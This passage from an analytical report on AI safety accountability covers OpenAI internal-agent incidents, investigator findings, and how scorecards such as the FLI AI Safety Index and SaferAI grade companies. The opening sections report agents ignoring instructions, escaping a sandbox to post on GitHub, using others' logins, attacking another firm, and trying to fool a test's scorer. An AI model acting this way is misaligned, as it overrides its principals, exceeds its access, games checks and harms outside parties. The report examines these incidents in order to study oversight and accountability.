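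OpenAI also had evidence of autonomy before July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, describes another internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed conflicting instructions from the task, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI suspended use of the model because of incidents like this.

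OpenAI admits that its evaluations missed this kind of behaviour. In February it relied on indirect tests to say that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The later failure makes those tests less reassuring, but it involved a different model, so it doesn't show that the February claim was wrong.

### What the August reports confirmed

The outside investigators had extensive access, within limits set by OpenAI. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI excluded from their review the incidents in earlier training, the attack on its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before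 publication and weren't asked to check it.

| Claim made in July or early August | What the August reports add |
|---|---|
| The agents worked for days without human direction | Confirmed |
| OpenAI didn't know that its agents had escaped | Confirmed for July, but one team had seen disallowed internet access in late May |
| There had been earlier warnings | Confirmed, with dates |
| The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test | Partly corrected: METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored |
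| Monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests | Left open: OpenAI says that its monitors didn't run on these evaluations |
| The main model had reached Critical | Left open |

METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without stealing them. Submitting those answers would have been enough, but the agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them, so they went looking for ways to fool it. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

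None of this makes the models less capable, but it shows why an incident is better evidence of what a model can do than of why it acted as it did. Even OpenAI, which had access to the logs, gave an incomplete explanation at first. The investigators could add little about adherence because they weren't asked to decide whether a model was Critical or whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

METR also acknowledges that it considered that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern influenced some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

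### Why only an accident made this visible

A model that stays inside the company leaves almost none of the usual public traces. The research model had no release date, no system card and no customers who could test it. Outsiders learned that it existed because it attacked another company, which detected the attack and disclosed it.

In each of the earlier incidents, one of these steps was missing. Agents were using other people's Hugging Face logins in May, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until August. The GitHub post was public from the start, and several people used its method in their own work, but they couldn't tell from the page that a model had escaped from a sandbox to post it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI disclosed that escape at least ten weeks after it happened.

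Suppose, for illustration, that the model reaches someone else's systems in half of all serious internal incidents, that half of the victims notice, and that half of those who notice tell the public. Outsiders would then hear about only one incident in eight, unless the developer disclosed the rest. A company with no known incidents may therefore be no safer than OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

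Under SB 53, developers send California summaries of internal risk, normally every three months, but the public cannot see them. Transformer reports that an earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, and that companies fought the requirement until legislators dropped it. A single science adviser reviews the summaries, and the law sets no minimum for what they must contain. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer.

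Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not until January 2028. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and examine their training data. Investigators with that access could test whether the research model was Critical if OpenAI still has a copy, which it probably does, since it says it moved the model's weights into restricted storage.

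## Scorecards: adding the evidence up into a grade

Each leak, test or system card is evidence about one company, and usually about one model. Scorecards combine many pieces of evidence into a grade so that readers can compare companies quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on a scale from A+ to F, and Anthropic came first with a C+.

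### How the institute arrives at a grade

1. Staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its models. They use company documents, press reports, benchmark scores and a 35-question survey of the companies. For this edition they stopped on 3 June.
2. They arrange the evidence in grading sheets for six domains, with a column for each company.
3. Reviewers give each company a letter for each domain they know well. They may weigh the indicators within a domain as they like.
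4. The institute turns the letters into numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, F is 0, and a plus or minus is worth about 0.3). It averages the reviewers' numbers for each domain, then averages the six domains.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
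| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

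According to the institute, Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment, although the top three companies all have a C+ in it. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth since the winter edition, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Two of the three failing grades depend on rounding. The institute appears to round down in its table, so xAI's 0.65 is an F, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. If it rounded to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would get a D-, Anthropic would get a B-, and only Mistral would fail. The institute also rounds inconsistently. It gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table, which is a drop since winter, but as a C+ in the text, which is not.

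### From evidence to grade: outside testing

One of the six indicators in risk assessment covers whether independent experts had meaningful access to a model before its release. The grading sheet gives reviewers this evidence, among other details:

| Company and model | Outside testers | When they finished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the American and British government institutes | After broad use inside the company |
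| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Not specified |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and Irregular | Before broad use inside the company |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to its survey answer | Not applicable |
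| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral | No public mention | Not specified |

Reviewers considered this alongside the other five indicators and a written scale, on which a C means partial assessments with "little external input" and an F means no credible assessment. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead in the domain to its broader tests and varied outside testers, while reviewers faulted Anthropic for a "minimal external footprint". So this indicator probably helped OpenAI overtake Anthropic.

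Outsiders can't trace its effect further, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. If every reviewer weighed the six indicators equally, a company that went from F to A on outside testing would gain 4.0 / 6 ≈ 0.67 points in the domain and 0.11 overall. If they all gave outside testing half the domain's weight, the company would gain 2.0 points in the domain and 0.33 overall.

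The institute also summarised this evidence incorrectly. It writes that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests relate to internal deployment, but its own sheet shows that Meta did too. Meta's answer was also better than OpenAI's. The reviewers had the sheet and may have given Meta credit, but someone who reads only the summary would not know that Meta had disclosed anything on this point.

### Silence, candour and the choice of model

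OpenAI's frank answer about timing drew some criticism. The institute recommends that the company assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins. It made no such recommendation to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, neither of which specified the timing.

On the whole, though, companies that answered the survey did better. The five that responded (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. xAI didn't respond, for the first time since the first edition. Responding is itself one of the ten indicators in information sharing, and the answers fill gaps elsewhere. The ranking doesn't prove that the other four placed lower because they didn't respond, since a company that does more safety work has more to report, and Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01.

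Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing, and got an F in risk assessment. So did Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which had said nothing. The reviewers may have assumed that silence meant bad news. That inference was weak for OpenAI's missing risk tiers and is only somewhat stronger here. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

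A company's grade also depends on which model is assessed. The sheet marks all nine companies "Not Mentioned" under independent review of safety evaluations. METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 only three months earlier, but the institute was grading Opus 4.7. Anthropic had also run controlled trials of whether Opus 4.6 helps people with dangerous biology, but it didn't repeat them for Opus 4.7. A company that releases models often can lose credit for recent work this way.

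### What the weights do

All six domains count equally, although some contain four indicators and one contains ten. The table shows how much each indicator contributes to the final grade if reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain equally. The last column marks the indicators that relate to adherence, at least loosely.

| Domain | Indicators | Share of final grade for each | Indicators that bear on adherence |
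|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% | Dangerous-capability tests, methods for drawing out abilities, independent review, outside testing |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% | None |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | None |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% | Internal monitoring and control |
| Governance | 4 | 4.2% | None |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% | Incident reporting, Seoul commitments |

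xAI's fall shows how much the choice of domains can matter. Its F in current harms means a score below 0.7. If the score was below about 0.3, leaving out this domain would lift xAI from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute also added two indicators to the domain in this edition, on major safety incidents and on military use. Reviewers criticised xAI for the mass generation of sexual images of children with Grok, which is the kind of evidence that the new incidents indicator covers. Some of xAI's fall may therefore reflect a new question and not a change in how it tests its models.

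The evidence on military use includes US government allegations that Z.ai and Alibaba have helped the Chinese military. Z.ai says this lacks "a factual basis", and Alibaba calls the claims "completely false". The institute marks the allegations as disputed and prints the denials, but each reviewer decides how much the allegations count. To be fair to Chinese companies, the institute also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law, because companies there may publish fewer voluntary promises when they expect the state to set the rules.

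### How far the reviewers agree

Outsiders can't tell from the published averages how much the reviewers disagreed. A company averages 2.0 whether five reviewers all give it a C or give it two As, a C and two Fs. The reviewers' comments show at least one disagreement. In governance, where DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for the three companies, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

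The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the Codex dispute. This doesn't make her grades wrong, but publishing each reviewer's grades would let readers check whether any one reviewer had much influence.

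### How much of the index concerns adherence?

Strictly counted, only one of the 37 indicators (less than 3%) measures whether companies kept a promise about safety frameworks, namely their Seoul pledge to develop them. Six others record things that frameworks commonly promise, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring models used inside the company. Including these brings the total to seven, which is 19% of the indicators and about 19% of the final grade under equal weights.

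Even 19% is too high, because reviewers grade how good a company's conduct is, not whether it matches the company's promise. For instance, according to the sheet's entry on deception by Grok 4.1, "no formal threshold or tier is assigned". That may be true of the model card, but xAI's framework did set a threshold, the MASK limit. A reviewer who relied on this entry would not have known there was a promise to check.

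### SaferAI's scores for the texts

SaferAI grades only the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process, with each of the four areas counting equally. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

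Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would score 51%. The low scores partly reflect a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational.

Each of the 780 scores comes with a quotation, the graders' reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that thinks it deserved 50% on a criterion instead of 25% can therefore argue about the quoted text, which it can't do with the institute's averages.

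These scores measure only part of a framework's adequacy. A company gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores don't measure adherence, because Stelling and colleagues take the frameworks at face value. They warn that this may overrate companies with detailed promises and poor follow-through. Their example, Grok 4's missing model card, is weak because xAI's draft framework did not cover that model.

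The study finds that vague wording makes it hard to "determine whether commitments have been kept". Most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Many also promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on involving internal auditors, who could check things that outsiders can't.

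A developer might object that it does more than it writes down, or that detailed promises expose it to lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices companies should document publicly, and that legal exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

Anthropic's first place in both scorecards is weaker confirmation than two independent results would be, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the safety frameworks domain. The institute's reviewers still do their own scoring. SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, which it discloses, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

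### How quickly a grade goes stale

SaferAI's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version could score lower because it lacks the pledge to pause, or higher because it includes Risk Reports and outside reviews.

The institute's grades went out of date even faster. xAI's new framework, without the MASK limit, took effect on 30 June, so its framework grade was already outdated when the index appeared. OpenAI came first in risk assessment in the same month as the Hugging Face breach. The reviewers could not have known about the breach, but a reader in August could easily have assumed they had considered it.

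### Logging individual acts

The Midas Project has tried both grades and a log. For its Seoul Tracker, The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen companies that had made the Seoul pledge. Ten, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. These grades measure whether companies kept their promise to write a framework, not whether they followed the framework itself.

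Gallagher sorts recent cases from Watchtower, the project's log, by whether the company evaded the rules (OpenAI over Codex and Google over Deep Think), ignored them (xAI over MASK) or changed them (Anthropic over its pledge to pause). A count of breaches should leave out Anthropic's revision, because changing a rule isn't the same as breaking it.

A log has a big advantage over a grade for judging adherence. Each entry identifies an act and the rule it may have broken, so the company can respond to the allegation, as OpenAI, Google and xAI all did. A mistake about one of 37 indicators is much harder to notice once it is averaged with the others.

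But the number of entries is a poor measure of how well a company behaves. A company that makes 40 promises and breaks two will have two entries in the log, while one that makes three and keeps them all will have none. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework to violate. Candid companies also give watchdogs more to log, as OpenAI did with Codex. A fairer log would list every promise in each framework and mark it kept, broken or unclear, though outsiders would have to mark many unclear.
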